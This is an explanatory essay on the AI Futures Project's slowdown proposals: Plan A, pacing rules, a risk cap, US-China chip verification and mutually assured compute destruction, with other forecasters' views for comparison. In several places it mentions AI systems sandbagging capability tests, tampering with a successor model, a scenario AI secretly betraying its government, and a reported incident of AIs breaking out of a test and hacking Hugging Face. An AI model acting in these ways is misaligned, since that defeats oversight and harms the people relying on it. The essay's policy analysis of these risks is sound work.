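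All five thought Plan D was the most likely path and Plan A was among the least likely. They had mixed feelings about Plan B because it might gain more time than Plan C, but it carries a high risk of war, and a government could easily carry out the sabotage without the slowdown.

### The case for stopping altogether

Under Plan S, governments halt frontier development indefinitely. They track most AI chips, ban research into better algorithms and let companies keep running the models they have. The group wrote that Plan S "might be better than Plan A" and granted that a simple ban would be harder for well-meaning officials to get wrong.

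It recommended Plan A anyway, arguing that a shutdown deal would probably collapse within a decade or so into another race. Alignment researchers would have made less progress by then because they would have had only older AIs to study. There would also be more chips. In August the AI Futures Project called computing power that a treaty keeps out of AI development "dry tinder", because it could enable a very fast takeoff if the treaty dissolved. Plan A has the same problem, so it includes a scheme for destroying data centres if the deal fails.

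In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of MIRI said Plan A was unlikely to work as written. He expected that people using AIs to work on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thought the honest finding would be that nobody should approach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. But he called the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, and thought that attempting Plan A might produce the evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

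The disagreement depends on guesses about how long a treaty would last and whether expert-level AIs can do trustworthy alignment work. If they can't, the five years at the ceiling would achieve little, and the group would lose most of its reason for preferring Plan A. If they can, Plan S would give up the best chance of solving alignment. In the scenario, nobody can find out in advance, but under Plan A people would learn the answer while they could still stop.

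Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique the drafts, wanted a slower handover of power to the AIs than the scenario describes. Mowshowitz wanted that too, and reports that the group agrees. Ngo also suggested removing the dates so that readers would focus on the details. Mowshowitz replied that people would then have complained first about the missing dates.

### Four options for the United States alone

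In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The group responded on 5 August by proposing rules that the United States could adopt by itself. It used "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level are created, so a company could pace while serving more customers than ever.

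The group had spent "the better part of a week" on the ideas. It warned that none was as well thought out as AI 2040 and hoped to have something more solid in a few months. It suggested starting with the simplest option and moving towards the hardest, using only one of the two options in between.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. Companies could still stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could go on making models cheaper to run. Allowing safety research would be hard, since an inspector would have to tell it apart from ordinary development. The group saw the pause as a stopgap and suggested skipping it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far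 enough away.

The next option would set minimums for how companies use their computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making their AIs more capable. To close loopholes, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on their own customers' data. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check compliance. The group assumed that the safety research would also improve capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, so it modelled the rule as leaving companies 10%. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their computing power on AI research, so the rule would cut that roughly fivefold.

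The group's main objection to its own minimums is that a constant percentage causes most of its delay while AIs are still fairly weak. The group would rather have the delay late in the intelligence explosion, when going too fast is riskier and smarter AIs can help with safety research and government. It also wanted officials to measure capabilities, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the percentages accordingly. A company might train its AI to underperform on such tests, but the group thought auditors could usually catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing what it could do.

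Under the other middle option, the nine-month rule, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it, the reverse of today's order. A misaligned AI would also have to wait before it could tamper with its successor. When the group ran both options through the AI Futures Model, the nine-month rule allowed faster progress than the minimums at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

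The group's story of Plan D helps explain the difference. In it, AI makes software research 5 times as fast in early 2030 and 250 times as fast late that year. A company under the nine-month rule would still be using the fivefold model when it finished training the 250-fold one. But if AI's speedup of research rose only from 1.5 times to 1.7 times over nine months, the rule would slow the company very little. The group hoped that people who doubt rapid self-improvement might therefore accept the rule.

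A reader pointed out that capabilities would accumulate without real-world feedback on alignment, and that it would be hard to determine when a model's training had ended. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of an AI count as AI research. The group thought they could do this with some trial and error.

The post's hasty drafting is most visible in its treatment of the nine-month rule. The group presented the rule as one of its four options, but later in the same post it listed limits on using AIs for AI research among "the proposals that we didn't include above" and said it had not had time to evaluate them in as much depth. The later passage looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. The inconsistency makes it hard to tell how firmly the group supported the rule.

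The last option is a cap on risk, which the group considered ideal if a government could run it well. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates and require each company to stay under a limit. A company with a strong safety case could then go faster. Unlike a limit on computing power, the cap would also give companies a reason to adopt safer but less efficient methods, or to withdraw a model caught trying to align its successor to itself.

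The group listed several ways this could go wrong. Assessors may be inaccurate, and companies will press them to find low risk. Near-term limits do little to encourage long-run alignment research. An official could also use a subjective judgement to punish a company he dislikes, which is much harder with a percentage rule that applies to everyone.

### What 1% a month adds up to

The group illustrated a risk cap with a hypothetical example. Assessors believe that takeoff from the Automated Coder to AGI would take 1.5 years at full speed and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. With the cap, the United States could reduce that risk to about 40% while staying ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group wrote, this means an average risk of roughly 1% per month for each.

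The group did not say how many months it had in mind. If each of three companies runs the same independent risk *r* of a takeover every month for *n* months, the chance of no takeover is (1 − *r*)³ⁿ. For a total risk of 40%, the monthly risk *r* must make this chance equal 60%.

An 18-month takeoff has 54 company-months, so *r* is 0.94%. This matches the group's rough figure, but 18 months is how long takeoff lasts at full speed, and a risk cap is supposed to make it last longer. If takeoff lasts 30 months, *r* has to fall to just under 0.6%.

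| Length of takeoff | Monthly limit per company for a total risk of 40% | Total risk if the limit is 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.94% | 42% |
| 30 months | 0.57% | 60% |

A government that copied the 1% figure and succeeded in slowing companies down could end up with a total risk of about 60% if companies used all the risk it allowed them, though that would still be below 75%. To control the total, the government would need either a limit on it or a monthly limit that tightens as takeoff gets longer. The group did plan to vary the limit, since early months should carry less risk than later ones, but it gave this as a reason to set the maximum above the average.

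The group admitted that the 1% cap was "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Also, nobody is yet producing the risk estimates that the cap depends on, since METR's risk report on the leading companies contains no numerical ones.

### When to start

The group was confident about starting aggressive pacing at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, for which its members' median forecasts ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about starting it in August 2026, which some called clearly good and others called neutral or only slightly good. All of them wanted the government and companies to try moderate pacing immediately, beginning with a safety minimum of 5–20%.

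The case for waiting to slow down is that the United States may only be able to do so for a limited time before China catches up. The group estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. If the United States slowed down for a year before the Automated Coder, it might not be able to do so afterwards, when a slowdown would do more good.

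There were also reasons to start slowing down early. A government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after AIs have passed more dangerous ones. Starting early sets a precedent and gives officials practice. Because American companies guard their models poorly, racing ahead might simply give China better models to steal.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project post thought the government could not start on time, although the group had written that Washington could require pacing "today with essentially no further preparation". He said that no existing law mentions the allocation of computing power or limits on training, and that courts would probably reject an attempt to stretch emergency powers that far. He said a new statute would need committees, sixty votes in the Senate, a funded agency and a rule that companies could challenge in court.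 He estimated that this would take four to six years. Counting from August 2026, that means 2030 to 2032, at or after the end of the group's range for the Automated Coder.

Someone replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of September 2001 and during the Covid pandemic, and that officials already pressed AI companies without a statute. That is a fair answer for a pause during a visible crisis, but it doesn't help much with a standing system of auditors. Another commenter noted that METR's deep access at Anthropic is voluntary, unlike the access bank examiners have by law, so the company could withdraw it just when an audit began to constrain training. The legal critic advised drafting a bill now, which takes little work and fits the group's advice about early preparation better than anything on its own list.

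Over the autumn the group argued more firmly for starting to slow down and relied less on the government moving first. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that cutting AI research to, for example, 10% of companies' computing power would significantly slow the race, and that the government should intervene. On 10 November, the day the group moved its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies themselves "should begin pacing as soon as possible". In August the group had written that aggressive pacing should start immediately if the Automated Coder was very near, so the new forecast settled the question that had divided its members.

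Lifland proposed that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power and let independent auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) set out the steps eight days later. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't, and publish the share of computing power each group used. A company that claimed to be pacing its AI development could then prove it to its rivals without waiting for Congress.

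A weak point of Larsen and Dean's proposal is that it relies on AIs and people to separate safety from capabilities research case by case. In August the group had relied on publication so that no regulator would have to do this. Larsen and Dean concede that they have no precise definition, and try to err on the safe side by counting any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research.

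They also estimated that capping capabilities work at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, which they thought "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. A fixed percentage cap has a limited effect because the amount of computing power it allows still grows as fast as the total. For example, if a company spends half its computing power on AI research and its total triples every year, cutting the share to 15% takes research back to the amount it had about thirteen months earlier, and growth then continues at the same rate. The growth rate in this example is invented, and the calculation ignores AI's own contribution to research.

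Larsen and Dean wanted governments to use the year to set up something more durable, either Plan A or Plan S. The group had recommended one over the other in July, but by November it apparently would have welcomed either.

### Doubts that slowing is needed

Many critics reject the premise of AI 2040. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found all of it so implausible that he did not know where to start. He described a wide disagreement between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who don't. Mowshowitz thinks Lee is wrong, but agrees that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

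Alexander had written that if AI merely brought some impressive inventions in the 2040s, he was wrong about everything and none of it mattered much. One Astral Codex Ten reader objected that, in that case, slowing AI would delay those inventions for no reason, while falling birth rates and other problems continued without the best tool for solving them. Another replied that people who don't fear an AI takeover still have to worry about extreme concentration of power.

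The promise of rapid growth during the slowdown depends on the same powerful AI that the doubters don't expect, so it does not settle the question. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto cites, doubted that 50% growth in a single year is realistic. If he is right because AI is weaker than the group thinks, the benefits of Plan A shrink along with the danger, but the costs of inspectors, permits and lost research remain.

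A more moderate position is to prepare without committing to a slowdown. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* accepts that companies are making rapid progress towards automating AI research, but is less sure how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It favours some preparation now, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American government's AI agency, finds it harder to separate preparing from slowing. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to brake hard later.

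The kind of pacing a government picks matters a great deal to someone unsure whether the doubters are right. Lifland distinguishes conditional pacing, which takes effect only when a risk assessment or capability test shows it is needed, from unconditional pacing, such as a fixed cap on research computing throughout takeoff. The risk cap is conditional, and the nine-month rule is nearly so, since it slows research little if AI isn't speeding it up. A fixed cap holds research back by the same amount whether or not the danger is real.

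Lifland was nevertheless most enthusiastic about the cap on research computing. If governments only delay training runs, he argued, researchers keep finding better algorithms that nobody has yet used. Those improvements could all take effect at once when a government approves the next run, and in the meantime China could steal them.

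## What happened to the proposals on China and on who controls the strongest AI?

If one country slows its AI development, its rivals may not. In AI 2027, the American government dealt with this by gathering most of the country's AI computing power into one company. Plan A, in July 2026, instead called for a deal with China before anyone had superintelligence, and for strong AI to be in the hands of several companies in several countries. Four weeks later the group changed the order, putting American rules first and the deal with China second.

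### One company against China

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses up most of its lead rebuilding its AI in a safer form. The president restores the lead by using the Defense Production Act to move the computing power of OpenBrain's American rivals to OpenBrain. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a paper on government-run AI development, explains that under this law the government can make firms take on work it considers necessary for national defence, and the president can decide where supplies go.

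Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain in footnotes why there is no court fight in the story. The rivals' leaders agree not to sue and accept token payments for their computing power. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. The United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power, but the project can use only about 50%, because the rest of the American share is in small clusters or is needed for critical work.

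The United States and China then try to sabotage each other's projects, and American cyberattacks slow the Chinese one by about 25%. By 2028 both countries have superintelligent AIs, which help negotiate a peace treaty. To enforce it, the two governments replace their AI chips with new ones, and they can start with the most important chips so that either side would soon have a lot to lose by cheating. But the Chinese AI is misaligned and secretly betrays its own government. The writers considered whether the White House could have convinced China of the betrayal by swearing to it under a lie detector, but they thought China wouldn't trust an American lie detector and its own AIs might have sabotaged a Chinese-made one. In 2030 the Communist Party falls in a bloodless coup.

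In the ending, China signs a treaty that its own AI has already betrayed, so it is a poor model for negotiators. The writers had already said they did not recommend the ending, and in a footnote they compared the oversight committee to the "conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a few people with the power to shape all later generations. If the committee permanently kept honest superintelligent AIs from the public, they would count that as subverting democracy.

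In mid-2025 the group's actual advice on China was much closer to its later Plan A. It wanted the two countries to ease their competition and to enforce any slowdown with inspectors and verification built into chips. It did not ask the government to merge the companies. The group expected the United States to stay ahead, and titled one of its 2025 posts *Why America Wins*. In the scenario the American advantage is mostly in chips. In early 2027 OpenBrain has twice the computing power of its Chinese rival, and the other American companies together have five times the rival's. China's chips are also worse on average and harder to connect.

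### How the two governments would check each other

Under Plan A, the United States and China make their deal while AIs are still much weaker than in the slowdown ending, so enforcement has to rely on people and hardware. The steps below combine Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten with the AI Futures Project's description of the halt.

1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories make them. The governments order them all to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check.
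2. Each country shows the other where its existing chips are. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors trace the rest through the manufacturers' customer records.
3. Companies stop training new models but keep running the ones they have. Technicians fit the data centres with equipment that allows only this, which the group calls inference-only retrofitting.
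4. The governments move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites". Each country's auditors inspect the other's sites and make sure that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment.
5. Companies start training again under joint rules, including a limit on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate.

A retrofit can work because chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data at high speed, whereas chips that answer customers' questions need to exchange much less. Equipment that slows the connections between groups of chips can therefore make large training runs impractical while leaving most service to customers intact.

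Alexander estimated that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. The group wrote in August that without this preparation, each country might have to temporarily shut down most of its AI chips to prove it was complying. According to the summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. This makes verification research one of the cheapest items on the group's list.

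### The chips that inspectors miss

The group estimated that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips in both countries. Alexander's explanation focuses on whether China could hide enough chips to matter. AI 2027 put China's stock in mid-2026 at the equivalent of 3 million H100s. If inspectors missed 1.5% of that, China would keep the equivalent of 45,000 H100s, worth about $1.8 billion at the $40,000 per H100 that Alexander gives. That is enough for a serious research project, but less than 2% of the size of OpenBrain's cluster in late 2025 in the scenario.

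The hidden share would also shrink over time, because inspectors at the factories would stop new chips from reaching a secret project while the monitored data centres kept growing. If monitored computing power doubled every year, the hidden 1.5% would fall to about 0.05% after five years. This supports the group's claim that a covert project couldn't keep up with the open ones. However, the secret project could use any algorithms that the open projects published, so it would be less far behind in capabilities than in computing power.

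A cheat might also try to build an AI out of ordinary computers, which Plan A mostly leaves alone. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that this would work poorly, because many small chips waste most of their power waiting for data from each other. He writes that the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model.

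Kokotajlo was more worried about chips that nobody could account for. Smugglers have brought American chips into China despite export controls, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are. If both governments wanted a deal but China couldn't say what had happened to a large batch of chips, the Americans would suspect a secret project, and China couldn't prove otherwise. Kokotajlo therefore thought it was more important for the Chinese government to know where China's chips were than for the American government to know. He wanted the United States either to enforce its export controls properly or to repeal them.

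In AI 2027, American superiority in chips decides the outcome, but by July 2026 Kokotajlo was judging chip policy partly by whether it would help China prove that it was keeping its promises.

### Why either government would sign

Kokotajlo thought China probably wouldn't want a deal yet, because its leaders expected time to be on their side and did not take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. He thought they might change their minds if they became more worried after incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's AIs broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. They might also change their minds if they realised that their shortage of computing power would keep them behind until someone else had superintelligence.

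Kokotajlo guessed that the United States was less likely than China to want a deal, because it is leading and has more to give up, though he did not feel strongly about this. He argued that American officials had reasons to want one even if AIs never escaped control. A national security official who wants to beat China because China isn't a democracy should also care whether the United States remains one. If the president and a company's chief executive fought over who commanded a superintelligence, the winner might become a dictator. Countries left behind might also start a war before they lost the ability to win it.

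Kokotajlo's precedent was America's wartime alliance with the Soviet Union, more than nuclear arms control. The two countries coordinated every day and shipped supplies while spying on each other, and the alliance had seemed out of the question until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. He also had evidence of a sort from about 100 war games, in which the American and Chinese players quite often agreed to unplug their data centres, but usually only after a superintelligence had gone rogue.

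The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change that the policy needs. Alexander concedes part of this, writing that the scenario simply assumes that America acts wisely, while China and other countries behave as they naturally would. The scenario can therefore help show whether China could cheat, but it reveals little about whether an American president would make the offer. War games can't settle the second question either, because the players don't face an election or a CEO who has funded their campaign.

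### Mutually assured compute destruction

A deal that lets companies keep building data centres creates a new danger. If the deal collapses after several years, both countries will return to the race with far more chips than before. Kokotajlo estimated that they might have ten or even a hundred times as many as they would have had without the deal, so the takeoff could be much faster than the one they avoided. If computing power doubles every year, it grows tenfold in a little over three years and a hundredfold in less than seven.

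The group's answer is a scheme that it calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal breaks down, each country loses the data centres built since it began, which returns both roughly to where they started. Kokotajlo's interview describes two ways to do this, which the governments could combine:

- Each country holds a kill switch for the other's new data centres.
- Each country builds its new data centres near its rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The rival can then destroy them without killing anyone or attacking the other's home territory.

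The name recalls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier proposal by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote that any country making an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage it first. They see this as similar to nuclear deterrence. Under Plan A, the two governments agree beforehand on what they will destroy, and they use the threat to protect a deal rather than to discourage a race. Plan B, the group's own alternative of American sabotage, is closer to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

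The scheme can't fully restore the old situation, because researchers will remember any algorithms they discovered during the deal, and those algorithms will make the surviving chips more useful. This is one reason the group wanted companies to get most of their improvements from larger training runs. Returning to the old balance of computing power would also give the United States its lead back, so American hawks would have less to fear from the deal collapsing than Chinese hawks would.

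The threat to destroy the data centres might also be harder to carry out later in the deal. By 2036 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work and most people depend on a dividend from an economy run by AIs. Destroying the data centres would then wreck both economies, which is a strong reason not to break the deal. But a government might hesitate to destroy them even after catching its rival cheating, and acting on a false alarm would be a disaster.

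The scheme needs to work because the authors think it may be tested. Friedman reports that their analysis gives Plan A roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or a little over 6% a year if the risk is constant.

### From one project to many companies

Plan A's third principle is to spread AI among companies and countries with roughly equal capabilities. The footnotes to AI 2027 show that its writers were already worried about a few people controlling AI. In the slowdown ending, members of the oversight committee realise that a few of them could use the AIs to seize power, and they find flattering reasons to do so. An executive tells himself that he has to act before the president orders the AIs to be loyal to him personally, while the president tells himself that nobody elected the executive.

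Normally a would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials who will follow his orders. With obedient AIs he could replace anyone who refused, and he could do it on a server that few people monitored. In the story, the committee responds by changing the AIs' instructions, without a public vote, so that its formal orders outrank those of any individual leader.

In 2025 the group recommended safeguards inside whichever project had the strongest AI, such as logging a chief executive's queries. By 2026 it also wanted to prevent any project from getting far ahead of the others. Kokotajlo argued that a country with a temporary monopoly on superintelligence could destroy its competitors and would have a pressing reason to, because otherwise they would catch up. If several companies have similar AIs, none of them can do this.

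He expected the slowdown and the published research to let rivals catch up. Over a year or two, the two-country deal would grow into a consortium of most major countries, each regulating its own companies and checking on the others. They would also limit economic growth, because growth can upset the balance too. In Alexander's example, the United States grows by 150% a year and China by 100%, and after ten years the American economy has grown about nine times as much as the Chinese one.

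Kokotajlo admitted that equal capabilities weren't enough, because a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still run the world together. He relied on total research transparency to let everyone else see what values the companies were giving their AIs, and on a citizens' dividend to spread economic power. He also wanted voters to have honest AI advisers, and wanted governments to agree not to train AIs to be superhumanly persuasive. Asked whether public scrutiny would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, he said he didn't think it would be enough.

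Spreading AI will let more people misuse it. Kokotajlo thought the better-funded defenders would usually beat criminals and terrorists, but he made an exception for biological weapons, where one good pathogen might be enough. To limit this misuse, Plan A would keep the strongest AIs in monitored data centres and the riskiest industries in monitored zones. Access to AI would spread much further than control over the chips, which the two main governments would keep.

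Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and one of the best-known critics of AI 2027, had argued that power might spread by itself. In *My response to AI 2027*, he objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. He thought this was incompatible with the scenario's own prediction of cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He added that his arguments became stronger if AI took longer to develop. Plan A's ten-year delay would give other people time to build up their defences, which makes his picture more plausible than it was in AI 2027. Kokotajlo would presumably reply that nobody gets that time in a race.

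### Would governments take the companies instead?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that AI 2040 has no scenario in which the American government takes over the AI companies. The scenario's presidential candidates compete to propose more dramatic ideas about AI, and the reader thought a takeover would beat them all because it was the simplest. The government could use the Defense Production Act or follow earlier nationalisations. The reader doubted that the government would leave superintelligence in private hands while making a treaty about it with China. If officials did not believe in superintelligence, they would have no reason to make the treaty either.

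Some American officials were already considering similar ideas. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a 2024 report by the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission that called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that senior officials had discussed acquiring stakes in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of giving the government shares voluntarily. Such stakes would fall far short of a takeover, but they would give the government an interest in the success of particular companies.

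The objection is strong as a prediction, since AI 2027 depicted something close to the outcome it predicts and warned in a footnote that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. It is weaker as an argument that the treaty and private ownership are incompatible, because American companies own nuclear power stations under strict federal licensing, and a government can inspect a data centre without owning it.

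If the government took over the companies, though, one president would control all of the strongest American AIs, which would undo much of the third principle. Kokotajlo had this problem in mind when he said that letting a government audit the companies only shifts the question of trust from the companies to the government. He proposed letting the public see the research too, but a government that owned the companies could refuse to allow that.

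### Putting American rules first

Richard Ngo had criticised AI 2040 for assuming that the United States would regulate AI only as part of a deal with China. He argued that domestic worries might matter more in both countries. Kokotajlo said in a July interview with 80,000 Hours that he partly agreed and that the scenario was too "DC-brained". Many Americans already wanted strict rules whatever other countries did. He now wanted the United States to regulate its own companies and watch how China responded. If China raced ahead recklessly, the United States would seek a deal along the lines of Plan A.

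In August the group used this order in its domestic proposals, which begin with a temporary pause or limits on computing power. To explain why the United States could slow down alone without losing to China, it estimated that American companies were about four to eight months ahead in raw capabilities, but that China would need about a year to catch up if those companies halted.

The second figure is larger because Chinese companies would have less to copy if the Americans stopped. Making four to eight months' worth of progress in a year would put China at one-third to two-thirds of the recent American pace.

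The year that the group estimated is roughly how long a complete halt could last, and a milder slowdown could last longer. Suppose China could manage half the recent American pace on its own. If the United States slowed to that pace, China would gain on it only by copying the new American models and algorithms.

The group gave several reasons to think the risk was worth taking:

- China might follow the American example because it also wants AI to be safe.
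- If it didn't, the United States could speed up again before it lost its lead.
- Slowing down while companies improved their security could even increase the American lead.
- Experience with domestic rules would help the two countries run an international system later.

The second reason is less safe than it sounds, because officials would need to know how far behind China was, and China has strong reason to hide its best models. A government that speeds up again whenever its rival gets close also gives that rival little reason to believe it is serious about slowing down.

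The group acknowledged that domestic rules could gain at most about a year without China's participation, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. It still recommended building tools to verify a treaty, particularly the inference-only retrofit, and preventing countries from accumulating chips outside any future agreement. Mutually assured compute destruction became less prominent because a one-year slowdown in one country leaves much less computing power unused.

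The new order also delays the spread of control over the strongest AI. In Plan A, other companies and countries catch up because frontier research is public. The August proposals call for publishing only some safety research and trying to keep China behind, so they offer little to a country that wants an equal share of AI.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had drafted its own treaty before Plan A came out. In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented the institute's case for an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict research. Scher cited earlier arms control agreements as models and conceded that harmless AI work would be hard to tell from dangerous work.

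*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a fuller version published in November, would have the United States and China lead a coalition. The treaty would limit how many calculations a company could use to train a model, and the coalition would track AI chips to check that companies complied. That might not be enough, since better algorithms let a company build a stronger AI with the same number of calculations, so the treaty would also ban research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

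| | Plan A | The institute's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Stops briefly, then resumes under a shared limit on capabilities | Allowed only below a limit on calculations |
| Research towards superintelligence | Continues in public, except where governments restrict it | Illegal |
| Chips | Both governments track them and audit the data centres | The coalition tracks them and checks how companies use them |
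| AIs that already exist | People keep using them | People keep using them |
| End | Superintelligence from about 2040, if it is safe | No date, only when development can proceed without the risks |

The two proposals need much of the same equipment, so a government could fund verification without choosing between them. They differ most over whether to restrict knowledge. Plan A lets everyone learn how to build the most advanced AIs and has governments control the chips needed to do it, while under the institute's treaty governments try to prevent anyone from finding out how to go further. The treaty's approach reduces the danger from hidden chips, but it requires governments to police what researchers study, and Kokotajlo had objected to such limits on speech.

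The treaty also doesn't need to settle who should control superintelligence, because nobody is allowed to build it. Plan A has to settle that within about a decade of the deal, and its solution depends on every government keeping its companies transparent after they have reasons to hide their work.

### What the group kept, dropped and reordered

The group still wanted a verified agreement with China. Its 2025 advice included inspectors and checks on chips, and Plan A worked out how they might operate. The group also still feared that a few people could use AI to seize power, but its remedy became more ambitious. It first proposed safeguards inside the leading project, and later a world in which no project leads by much.

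Plan A drops the single American project that appears in the slowdown ending, but the group had never recommended that project, so comparing the two overstates how much its advice changed. The group's clearest change of mind came in the summer of 2026, when it put domestic rules ahead of the treaty. Kokotajlo attributed that change to American politics, not to a change in when he expected AGI.

That change made the plan easier to start, because the president and Congress don't need Chinese consent to regulate American companies. But sharing control of AI then depended on a second step, in which the United States would have to give up the lead that had made the first step safe.

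## Did other forecasters of near AGI revise their policies too?

Before November 2026, Kokotajlo's group changed its policy proposals several times without giving a new AGI date as the reason. Three other people who expected AGI fairly soon can be compared with the group, although they have published very different amounts. Leopold Aschenbrenner named 2027 ten months before AI 2027 came out, Ryan Greenblatt became a co-author of Plan A, and Ajeya Cotra now works at METR.

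| Forecaster | Date given | Change in 2025 and 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AGI by 2027 plausible (June 2024) | No known later date | No known later statement |
| Greenblatt | 25% chance that AI research is fully automated by the start of 2029 (early 2025) | Down to 15% in 2025, up to about 26% in April 2026 | A set of plans sorted by political will in 2025, then Plan A in July 2026 |
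| Cotra | AI that beats top experts at remote work "probably in the early 2030s" (October 2025) | In March 2026, said her January forecasts for software were too cautious | Early warning, transparency rules and a plan for redirecting AI labour (October 2025) |

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page monograph *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He wrote that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and reached that date by counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold gains, in effective compute. Gains from different sources multiply, so if bigger training runs and better algorithms each add half an order of magnitude a year, effective compute grows tenfold every year and a thousandfold in three. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", which means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already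 has, for instance by giving it tools.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the American government to end up running the project that built superintelligence. This was partly a prediction and partly advice, since he thought the survival of liberal democracy was at stake. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lists a trillion-dollar "nationalized cluster" and Chinese espionage at AI companies among the subjects of their interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

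Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against the evidence available by 21 May 2026. According to *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), which summarises the essay, Dubach judged eight technology and infrastructure predictions correct, including that electricity rather than chips would limit American data centres. Dubach judged that eight others had failed, including predictions of a voluntary merger of the AI companies, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls.

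So the failures in that summary are mostly political, which gave Aschenbrenner a good reason to reconsider his policy advice whatever he now thought about when AGI would arrive. He seems to have made no later public statement on either subject, or none that is easy to find. He went on to run a $1.5 billion hedge fund, and a fund manager has commercial reasons to keep a changed forecast private, so his silence is not evidence that he still holds his old views.

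### Greenblatt's dates moved both ways

Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AIs that may not share their developers' goals. His main forecasts are for the full automation of AI research, not for AGI.

In 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he lowered his chance of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives his reasons. At the start of the year he had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with automatic scoring) might bring very fast progress, with a 50% time horizon of eight hours by the time GPT-5 came out, but this hadn't happened. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, but the data also fitted a single jump when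 OpenAI released its o3 model, followed by a return to the older pace.

His reasoning about 2029 went in steps:

1. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.
2. At that rate, AIs would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks in about four years. Four years is enough for about 8.6 doublings, which is a nearly 400-fold increase.
3. To get there by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double every 96 days. He gave this a chance of perhaps 25%.
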